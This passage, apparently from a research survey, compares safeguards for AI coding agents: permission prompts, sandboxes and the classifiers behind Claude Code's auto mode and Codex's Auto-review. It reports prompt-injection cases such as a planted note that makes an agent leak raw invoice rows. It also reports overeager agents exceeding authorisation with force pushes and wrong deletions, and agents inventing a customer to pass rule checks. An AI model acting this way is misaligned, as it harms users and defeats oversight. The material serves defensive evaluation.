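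Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found similar inattention in *Are You Sure?*, a university study in which 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had already compromised. Participants noticed something wrong in 8.6% of cases with a single warning at the start, 20.0% with a constant reminder, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted their work. Technical professionals did no better than other participants. The differences between the warnings are uncertain because the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, but most people noticed nothing wrong even with the interrupting alert.

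### Fewer prompts

If attention falls as prompts accumulate, an obvious remedy is to ask less often, but how a system removes the prompts matters. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three designs with 113 people who don't work in software. Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass.

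One group approved every action. For the second group, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
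|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts about unrequested actions that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules removed many prompts but gave the weakest protection. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved most of what the assistant asked for. Participants in this group approved, at the time, 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

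The study doesn't explain why these users approved so much. Some of the most cautious decisions had already become "never" rules, which produced no prompts, and this would raise the approval rate for the remaining prompts. But it can't explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall. Participants in all three groups were also spending imaginary money, and Yan assigned some of the third group later, without randomisation. Still, the results don't support the idea that people who see fewer prompts will automatically read the remaining ones more carefully.

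Actions inside a sandbox's limits need no approval, so a sandbox can remove prompts without requiring the user to predict anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 112 simple file tasks. Codex, which used its sandbox, averaged 0.4 prompts per task, while Claude Code, which asked before most shell commands, averaged 0.9. Both completed at least 98% of the tasks.

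This advantage disappears if the sandbox blocks actions the task requires. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox push users to turn it off altogether. A prompt that asks the user to grant only the missing permission would leave the sandbox on.

### Approving a plan

Another way to reduce prompts is to have the user approve the whole plan at the start instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the coding agent Devin among the systems that do this. It also notes that plans give the user much more information than the usual prompt, which is often just a single-line raw command.

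The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they find dangers in them, because a user can reject a plan simply for being a bad way to do the job. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of respondents said they step in while an agent is working because it has misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% said they do so because it is about to run a risky command. Plan approval is probably best at catching misunderstandings, which also cause harm.

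In the example, the plan would not mention a download, so the harness can't treat approval of the plan as approval of whatever the agent later finds necessary. It should turn the plan into limits and ask the user again when the agent needs something outside them.

### Narrow and expiring grants

Many prompts offer a choice between allowing an action once and always allowing the tool. Allowing an action once leads to more prompts, while always allowing the tool grants too much access. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which adds choices in between. For example, when an agent asks to search for pricing data, the user can allow searches in `/project/sales/`. Later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of `/home/` triggers one.

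ConLeash uses a language model to describe each tool call by where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effects the call has. Fixed rules then check whether an earlier approval covers the call. Each description takes 4.7 seconds, which would add up over hundreds of calls unless the system could prepare most descriptions in advance or reuse earlier ones.

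Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. They chose a lasting but limited permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and a lasting permission for the whole tool in 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. Earlier approvals covered 41.9% of the tool calls, so these needed no new prompt. The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions and marked 291 points where the agent went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash detected 278 of them. None were detected with whole-tool permissions, because these set no limits for a call to cross.

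The small study shows that people will use narrower options when a prompt offers them, but not that they choose the right one. Before the test, only three of the sixteen participants said they read prompts carefully, and someone who doesn't read them may click the broadest option.

Repeated approval is also a poor reason to make a permission permanent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, rather than because their trust is growing. The study notes that Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI distinguish a single approval from one that lasts for a session or longer.

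There is little direct evidence on whether permissions should expire. ConLeash's user study didn't test expiry, and Santos-Grueiro's experiments with Portico showed that withdrawing a permission stops later reuse but can also leave work unfinished. An expiry date limits how long a bad decision lasts but doesn't improve the decision itself. The safest default is probably to end a permission when the command that needed it finishes, provided the agent can ask again.

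### Showing what an action would do

An approval prompt can be accurate and still omit the fact that matters. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but they don't show that the agent copied raw invoice rows into the file.

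The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were malicious.

| What the prompt contained | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
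| The user's original instruction and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The statement in the last row would tell the user that the attachment contains material from the raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from providing the facts at all. Stating the effect added a further gain of 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so this gain may be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, users approved 7 of 30 requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement.

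Better prompts took longer to read, and the fullest added about 17 seconds to each decision compared with the short description. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend almost half an hour more on them, and few people would keep that up for long. Detailed prompts are therefore practical only when they are rare. The volunteers also had good reason to stay alert, because malicious requests were as common as legitimate ones. Someone approving routine commands doesn't have that reason.

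The effect statement has to come from a reliable record of what happened, not the agent's own account, which an attacker may have influenced. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, it flagged 107 of 120 violations. If the monitor misses a violation, the user may trust the reassuring summary and approve the action.

The harness often can't predict what a shell command will do, but it can show the user which files and hosts the sandbox would let the command reach. Sometimes it can also run the command first and let the user decide afterwards.

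### Reserving prompts for actions that cannot be undone

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate store until the user accepts them. The agent can edit, rename and delete files without asking, and the user reviews the combined result at the end. Reading a secret can't be undone, so by default YoloFS asks before a command accesses the user's home directory.

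Suppose the agent builds a project that contains a malicious library. With an ordinary prompt, the user has to decide whether to allow `cargo build`, a routine command for building Rust programs, and sees nothing unusual. YoloFS runs the build without asking, then stops it and prompts the user when the library's code tries to open the user's private SSH key. This request is much easier to judge than the build command because the prompt names the key file.

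Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of them, the user approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The harm was permanent in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known.

On the 112 file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS needed 0.4 prompts per task instead of 0.9 and succeeded on 99% of tasks instead of 98%. In another 11 tasks, an ordinary command secretly did damage. The agent received a list of changed files after each command, and in 8 of these tasks it recognised the damage and reversed it. In the other 3 it accepted the changes, in one case because it took the deletion of the source directory for a normal part of deployment. The original files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes in the final review.

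A script answered the prompts in these tests, so the tests don't show whether a person would have noticed. The final review is also a request for approval, and it can be long. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found it difficult to review changes that were large or spread over several files. YoloFS gives the user a chance to correct a mistake before it becomes permanent. It can't recall an email or restore a deleted cloud database, so actions like these still need a decision beforehand.

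*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. In the example task, the harness can also make the installation safer before it asks. If the necessary build tools are already on the machine, it can download the source archive itself, save a copy of the library directory and build `exportlib` offline. The publisher's build code then has no connection through which to send anything out. The prompt might contain:

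```
Action       Build and install exportlib 3.2 from source
Reason       Your rule allows prebuilt packages only, and
             the package index has none for this version
Runs         Build code written by the package's publisher
Can read     The repository, Python, the installed libraries
             and the system files that programs need
Can change   The project's library directory and
             a temporary directory
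Network      None during the build
To undo      Restore the saved copy of the library directory
Choices      Allow this build once, or refuse and let the
             agent continue without it
```

The harness fills in every line from its own settings and records, so text that has misled the agent can't change the description. Restoring the old libraries is a complete fix only if nobody has used the new one outside the sandbox. The developer still has to decide whether to trust the publisher, and may want to look up the package before answering.

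## Letting a classifier approve

Claude Code and Codex can both let a classifier decide approvals in place of the user. These classifiers judge a whole command or tool call before it starts, while AgentBouncer's model decides on system calls as a program runs.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode settles many actions without the classifier. Anthropic's current documentation and its March 2026 account of the design describe this order:

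1. Claude Code applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules. It sets aside allow rules that would permit almost any code, such as `python *`, and restores them when the user leaves auto mode. Narrow rules such as `npm test` stay in force.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the working directory, where version control makes changes easy to review. Edits to protected files, such as shell startup files, go to the classifier.
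3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, mainly shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. The first stage answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage objects, a second stage goes through the same material with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, an unattended run would end at that point because there was nobody to ask. The current version refuses the action but lets the agent continue, so the limit no longer stops an unattended agent that keeps trying.

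The classifier's default rules block many actions, including force pushes, production deployments and mass deletion of cloud storage. Users can lift many of these blocks in conversation, but they have to be specific. For example, saying "You can force-push" without naming the branch doesn't lift the block. An approval normally covers one action.

Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party, whatever the user writes. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add further categories of action that the classifier must always block.

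The rules don't settle whether the agent may upgrade the library in the example. Simon Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) quotes the rules from the day auto mode launched. They allowed the agent to install packages that the repository already declared, provided the agent hadn't edited the declaration. This exception did not cover package names that the agent typed itself, as in `pip install "exportlib>=3.2"`. The classifier would therefore have had to decide whether a request to fix a test includes permission to upgrade a library. The developer could avoid this uncertainty by telling the agent that it may install version 3.2 of `exportlib`.

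### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages, the standing instructions in `CLAUDE.md` and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups such as file reads. Claude Code also adds some facts that it checks itself, such as whether a command would discard uncommitted work.

Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier because they might lead it to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. Like AgentBouncer, it also withholds tool output, to keep planted instructions from reaching the classifier. A separate program scans that output and warns the agent about suspicious passages.

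Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool output made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

Withholding text also makes some actions harder for the classifier to judge. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up.

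### From option to default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option on 24 March 2026. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise and API customers still had to choose it.

By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the built-in default, starting with version 2.1.283, for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. Users who had set another default generally keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Unattended runs start in manual mode unless someone selects another mode.

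### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released its own classifier in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Codex agent that decides whether the first may go beyond its sandbox. Actions inside the sandbox run without review.

For example, of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720. Auto-review's 99% approval rate is a poor measure of the quality of its decisions, for the same reason that users' 97% rate is.

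The two products give their classifiers different information:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, web requests and outside tools | Requests that would otherwise need the user's approval, mostly to leave the sandbox |
| Tool output | Withheld | Included where relevant |
| The agent's own text | Withheld | Visible messages included, hidden reasoning withheld |
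| After repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

In the example, Codex's reviewer could confirm from the test output and the changelog that the upgrade is necessary, but text planted in either could mislead it. Claude Code's classifier sees neither, which avoids that risk, but it has to judge the installation from only the developer's request and the command. Anthropic's comparison favours withholding such text, though it used only Anthropic's own model and a small set of cases.

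Auto-review remains a choice in Codex. In OpenAI's documentation from May 2026, approval requests go to the user by default.

### The companies' own tests

In March, Anthropic tested its classifier on three sets of actions. The first came from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second contained 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, where the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third consisted of artificial attempts to send data out.

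| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

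Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It is about nine of the 52 actions, and with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to a force push that overwrites its history.

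In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions. The 99.3% figure covers only running outside code, exposing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the additional misses too minor to block. These results don't show that Auto-review catches overeager actions better than auto mode, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones.

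### Tests by outside firms

Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, worked with Anthropic on a two-week pilot that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again. The share of all attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't say in its account who paid for the work.

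Part of that improvement could come from fixing the particular attacks that Apollo had shared. A second set of attacks, which Anthropic never received, is better evidence. On this set, the stronger classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version had also missed 12% of this set, the new miss rate would be just under 8%. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks of the same general kind.

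Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test of both products from the evaluator Trajectory Labs. It used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not been given, and ran each one ten times per model. The figures are attack success rates:

| Agent | Permission checks off | Classifier on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

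This test provides very little evidence about how well auto mode's classifier works. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it, so there were almost no successful attacks left for it to stop. Codex's rate fell by more than two thirds, but Codex's setting without checks also removes the sandbox, so Auto-review may not account for the whole drop.

The finding of zero successful attacks also needs some caution, because ten runs of the same scenario are not independent. With 72 distinct scenarios, the 3/*n* rule still allows a success rate as high as about 4% on similar ones. All the attacks ran through a browser integration built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic also says that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

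### Harm in flagged sessions

The tester study measured whether people notice a dangerous command. Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

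The comparison has real users and real damage in it, but three kinds of selection could produce the gap or change its size.

Auto mode was still optional, so users chose when to use it. Anthropic had advised them to keep reviewing sensitive infrastructure by hand. If they followed that advice, manual sessions would include more work on production systems, where serious harm is easier to cause. But auto mode sessions may have been longer, which would create more opportunities for harm and bias the result the other way.

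The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 24 caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be

24 / 381 = 6.3% and 24 / 1,000 = 2.4%,

although both modes were equally dangerous. These counts are invented, but Anthropic gives no flagging rates that would rule out a difference of this kind.

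Anthropic examined only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. Companies with valuable production systems may be less likely to agree, so the figures may not apply to them.

Randomly assigning users to a mode and counting harm across all their sessions would deal with the first two problems. Until someone does that, the gap is a reason to think auto mode is no worse than ordinary manual approval, but only weak evidence that it is more than twice as safe.

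### Can a probabilistic check replace a sandbox?

When auto mode appeared, Willison objected that AI-based protections against prompt injection are "non-deterministic by nature". A classifier may judge similar requests differently, whereas a sandbox set to block a host does so every time. He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections.

Repeated attempts make this difference more important. Suppose a classifier misses 7% of dangerous actions, independently each time. The chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is

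1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup> ≈ 52%.

If the agent has to stop after three blocks in a row, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.93<sup>3</sup>, or about 20%, assuming the attempts are independent. In practice they are not, since a classifier that recognises an action once will probably recognise it again. But a low miss rate per action can still leave a considerable risk over a long session.

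Willison also pointed to that morning's supply-chain attack on LiteLLM, a Python library. Auto mode's rules let an agent install the packages a project declares, which can include a compromised release if the project doesn't pin their versions. An agent in a sandbox that allows access to the package index would install the same release, but the sandbox could stop the malicious code from reading the user's keys or contacting the attacker's server. A classifier can't do this once it has approved the installation.

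The two companies accept much of this. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect systems like Auto-review to ever give deterministic guarantees, and report that testers misled it into approving some commands. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a boundary the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, and recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs certainty.

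But fixed limits can't take the user's intention into account. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. A sandbox that allows connections to the cluster would let the deletion through, because cancelling the right job uses the same connection. Fixed limits can also be wrong, however reliably they are enforced. Claude Code's sandbox, for instance, leaves credential files readable by default.

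By November, Willison (2026) wrote in *External sandboxes for coding agents* that auto mode and Auto-review "appear to work well", but still objected mainly that both depend on a model judging each action correctly. The post presents prototype sandboxes that run an agent's commands in a separate Linux system with access only to chosen folders and hosts. Willison considers this isolation most important for cheaper and smaller models, which make more mistakes and are easier to mislead.

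The remaining difference is mostly in the defaults. Codex starts with a sandbox and lets the user add a classifier, and Claude Code does the reverse. Codex's default is safer for code that nobody has examined, because a classifier can only judge a test command before it runs, whereas a sandbox also restricts what the tests do while they run.

### When to use a classifier, a sandbox or both

A sandbox works well for limits on which files and hosts an agent can access, but a classifier is more useful when the same operation can be right or wrong depending on what the user asked for.

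| Work | Suitable controls |
|---|---|
| Repairs within one repository, using known files and no network | A sandbox; actions inside it need no classifier |
| Open-ended coding that sometimes needs another host or directory | A sandbox, with a classifier for requests to go beyond it |
| Email, tickets or cloud services reached through outside tools | A classifier, deny rules and credentials with few permissions, because the local sandbox does not cover these services |
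| Unattended work on code from strangers | A sandbox without network access or secrets; a classifier only as an addition |
| Changes to production systems | Narrow credentials and careful review by a person |

For its own work, OpenAI uses a sandbox that developers can't switch off, a proxy that allows expected hosts and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, and Auto-review for requests to cross the sandbox boundary (*Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, 2026). If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises first adjusting the sandbox so that common safe work fits inside it.

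For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode for such work and checks every call by hand. Manual review protects the system only if the engineer reads each call, and few of Anthropic's paid testers seem to have done so.

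For the Python repair, the developer could turn on Claude Code's sandbox and leave auto mode running. The tests would then stay offline. When the agent needs the newer library, it names `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org` along with the install command, and the classifier reviews them together. If it approves, the sandbox's proxy opens those two hosts for that command alone. Even if the classifier makes a mistake, the installation can reach only approved hosts.

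## Measuring what tighter limits cost

Tighter limits can cost the user failed tasks, interruptions, time and money. Any single measure can make a bad policy look good, so an organisation should record all of these on the same set of tasks:

| Measure | What to count | How it misleads alone |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Tasks the agent completes correctly | It is usually highest with no limits, and can include tasks the agent completed by breaking a rule |
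| Attack success | Attempted attacks that take effect | An agent that does nothing scores a perfect zero |
| False denials | Refusals of harmless actions, and the commands and tasks that fail as a result | Many refusals do no damage, and one obstacle can cause dozens of them |
| Prompts per task | Questions the user has to answer | The number also falls if a rule allows everything |
| Time and money | Running time and model costs per completed task | Totals look good for an agent that gives up early |

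### Success that breaks the rules

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) count safe and unsafe successes separately. They tested customer-service agents on τ-bench, where an agent changes airline bookings or shop orders under written rules, such as checking the customer's identity first. In one run, the user was reluctant to give personal details, and the agent looked up an invented customer, "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test system accepted the lookup, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

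GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, completed 22.7% of the airline runs without a verifier and broke a rule in every one of them. With a planning step and a verifier that had access to the rules and could reject an action before it ran, the agent completed 23.3% of runs, again always breaking a rule. The verifier left task success almost unchanged but did not stop the rule-breaking, which a measure of task success alone would miss. Across both models and both kinds of task, the designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

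The paper reports that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals in the shop tasks. Yet about 72 of the 345 shop runs still reached the goal by breaking a rule, which is hard to reconcile with that rate. After three rejections in a row the system ran the agent's last proposal anyway, but that happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs with a verifier, too few to account for the 72. The verifier probably missed many invented customer numbers that a later audit caught.

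Sah and colleagues tested agents using models with 9 and 20 billion parameters. They conclude that agents recover poorly after a rejection, but most of the failures seem to come from weak models, since even runs with no rejection or error succeeded only 21.3% of the time. The rate was 18.7% for runs with a rejection but no error from the test system, and 7.7% for runs with both. Current frontier models would probably do much better.

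### Defences that stop the work

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built *AgentDyn*, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and combined the tasks with planted instructions to make 560 attack cases. In every task, the agent has to change its plan along the way, for example because a payment turns out to need a one-time password from an email. By their count, only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark on which several defences had done well, need this kind of replanning.

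These are the results with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | How it limits the agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | Selects the tools before the agent starts | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | Revises rules on tool calls during the run | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan and checks departures from it | 30.0% | 0.8% |

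CaMeL would rank first on attack success alone, but it failed every task because it writes its program before the agent has discovered what the task requires. Tool Filter removed tools that looked irrelevant at the start but turned out to be essential. Progent had preserved task success on AgentDojo, but its model often granted the wrong tools when given AgentDyn's larger sets. These mistakes accumulated until the rules blocked almost everything useful. Li and colleagues had told the agents not to ask for confirmation, so the results apply best to unattended work.

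The results in the table also come from an old model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without any defence completed 70.7% of tasks under attack, and only 0.9% of the attacks succeeded. Tool Filter could prevent very few additional attacks, yet it reduced that model's task success without an attack from 71.7% to zero. A team that changes its model should therefore check whether an old defence still prevents enough attacks to justify the tasks it causes to fail.

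Low attack success may also reflect weak attacks. AgentDyn's main test uses one standard wording for its planted instructions. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates stronger attacks on the same tasks. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, these raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a filter for suspicious text, from 6.6% to 14.8%.

Tighter limits need not cause such large losses on open-ended tasks. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, predict which tools the agent might need only one step ahead. When the agent makes a surprising choice, they look for planted text and remove only the passages that a second model confirms as malicious. In their own test on AgentDyn, attack success fell from 51.07% to 2.14%, while task success under attack rose from 35.36% to 47.50%.

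The same test shows why running time should be reported alongside task completion. Tool Filter took 24.6 seconds per task, less than half as long as an agent with no defence, but completed only 5.36% of tasks under attack. ActGuard took 105.7 seconds per task.

### Twelve agents under three policies

Boundary-Bench, which *Permission Denied* introduced in August 2026, measures how much an agent loses as an organisation tightens its limits. The researchers work for the company Accomplish AI, which funded the study. They tested twelve pairs of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Each pair attempted each task three times under each of three policies, for 9,612 runs in total:

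- **Control:** the agent has root (administrator) access, writable files and an open network.
- **Non-root:** the agent runs as an ordinary user, with no added limits on files or internet access.
- **Strict:** the agent is an ordinary user who cannot regain root access. It can write only to its workspace, temporary directories and a few others, and can reach only 205 listed domains and its model provider.

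The operating system and a network proxy enforced the limits. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so an agent that hit one saw only an ordinary error, such as a refused connection or a read-only directory.

The strict policy made seven tasks impossible. Six of them explicitly require files in protected directories, and the seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data that is not on the list. For the other 82, the researchers found at least one solution that works under the strict policy. The table shows how the runs on those 82 tasks ended:

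| Outcome | Control | Non-root | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Three-quarters of the loss appeared as soon as the agents lost root access. The strict policy added network, file and further privilege limits at once, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the rest.

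Agents seldom gave up. About 59% of the additional failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. Even successful runs took 13% more time and used 26% more tokens than successful control runs by the same agent on the same task. A time limit that suits an unrestricted agent may therefore be too short for a restricted one.

### The spread between models

The average hides large differences. This table covers six of the twelve pairs on the 82 solvable tasks, with the cost of one pass through all of them:

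| Model and harness | Success, control | Success, strict | Cost, control | Cost, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 82.5% | 79.3% | $41.65 | $51.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 69.5% | 57.3% | $12.54 | $13.63 |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 81.7% | 79.3% | $44.92 | $75.64 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 77.6% | 73.6% | $288.92 | $320.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 72.8% | 68.7% | $116.35 | $141.28 |
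| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 72.4% | 58.9% | $104.26 | $125.03 |

Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 scored almost the same without limits but nearly ten points apart under the strict policy. An organisation that chose between them on unrestricted scores could easily choose the wrong one. With only three runs per task, though, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost on the 82 solvable tasks rose by 68%. On all 89 tasks, its cost rose by 167%, from $46.20 to $123.49. Subtracting the cost of the solvable tasks leaves about $1.28 for one pass through the seven impossible tasks in the control condition, and $47.85 under the strict policy. The agent apparently kept working on tasks it had no permitted way to finish. Telling it in an error message that a policy blocked the action, and that retrying wouldn't help, might have saved much of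 that money.

Dividing total cost by completed tasks combines the two kinds of loss. Over all 89 tasks, the cost per completed task rose from about $0.63 to $1.85 for Grok 4.5 and from about $0.21 to $0.32 for Luna. Luna still looks cheap by this measure, but it completed about 19 fewer tasks than Grok 4.5 under the strict policy, and someone may have to do those by hand.

The results depend on the harness as well as the model. In the control condition, Luna completed 71.9% of all 89 tasks in Codex but only 34.5% in Grok Build.

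### Workarounds and broken solutions

To find out where the extra money went, the researchers ran Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under both the control and strict policies, and read all the strict-policy transcripts. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed at about 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Almost all the extra cost came from workarounds. Typically, the agent gave up on a blocked installation and built the development tools from source. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

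Most of the damage from the strict policy was predictable. Terminal-Bench includes a reference solution for each task, and the researchers replayed all of them under the policy before looking at any agent's results. The solutions still worked on 50 tasks but failed on 32, and the researchers had to write new ones for those.

| | Reference solution still works (50 tasks) | Reference solution breaks (32 tasks) |
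|---|---|---|
| Success, control | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Success, strict | 71.8% | 54.5% |
| Average cost compared with control | 1.14 times | 2.59 times |

The 32 tasks accounted for 83.5% of the additional failures. The second group failed more often under the policy because it blocked the usual way of doing the work, not because the tasks were harder, since the two groups had similar success rates without limits.

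A faulty check can exaggerate the loss from tighter limits. In one task, agents had to build the database program SQLite. They built it in their workspace, but the original check searched only places where an ordinary user couldn't install it. Every strict-policy run failed that check, while 80.6% passed a corrected one. The outcome percentages for the 82 tasks include such corrections, but the figures for individual models don't, so those figures overstate the loss under the strict policy by about a percentage point on average.

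Boundary-Bench measured how much tighter limits hindered agents, but it did not test whether the limits stopped attacks. The strict policy still allowed connections to `github.com` and Amazon's cloud addresses, and it restricted writing files but not reading them, so an attacker might still have found a way to steal data. It also allowed connections to both Python package hosts. The starting policy in the example task blocks all connections, so it could hinder the agent more unless the agent can request access during the run.

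### A testing procedure

An organisation can adapt the same method to its own work:

1. Collect past tasks with known solutions, and replay the solutions under the proposed policy. This needs no model. If a solution breaks, look for another that the policy permits. If there is none, either the policy has to change or the agent shouldn't do that kind of task.
2. Check the limits themselves before each run. For the Python example, a short script tries to read a private SSH key and connect to `pypi.org`, first directly and then from a child process. All four attempts should fail. The script then writes to the repository and the temporary directory, which should work. If any check gives the wrong result, discard the run instead of counting it against the agent.
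3. Run the agent on the same tasks at several levels, including an unrestricted control in a disposable environment. Keep the model, harness and time limit the same, and change one limit at a time where possible. Repeat some runs with planted attacks.
4. For each failed task, find out whether a refusal contributed to it and which rule was responsible.
5. Loosen the rule that causes the most false denials, as narrowly as possible, and run both the ordinary tasks and the attacks again.

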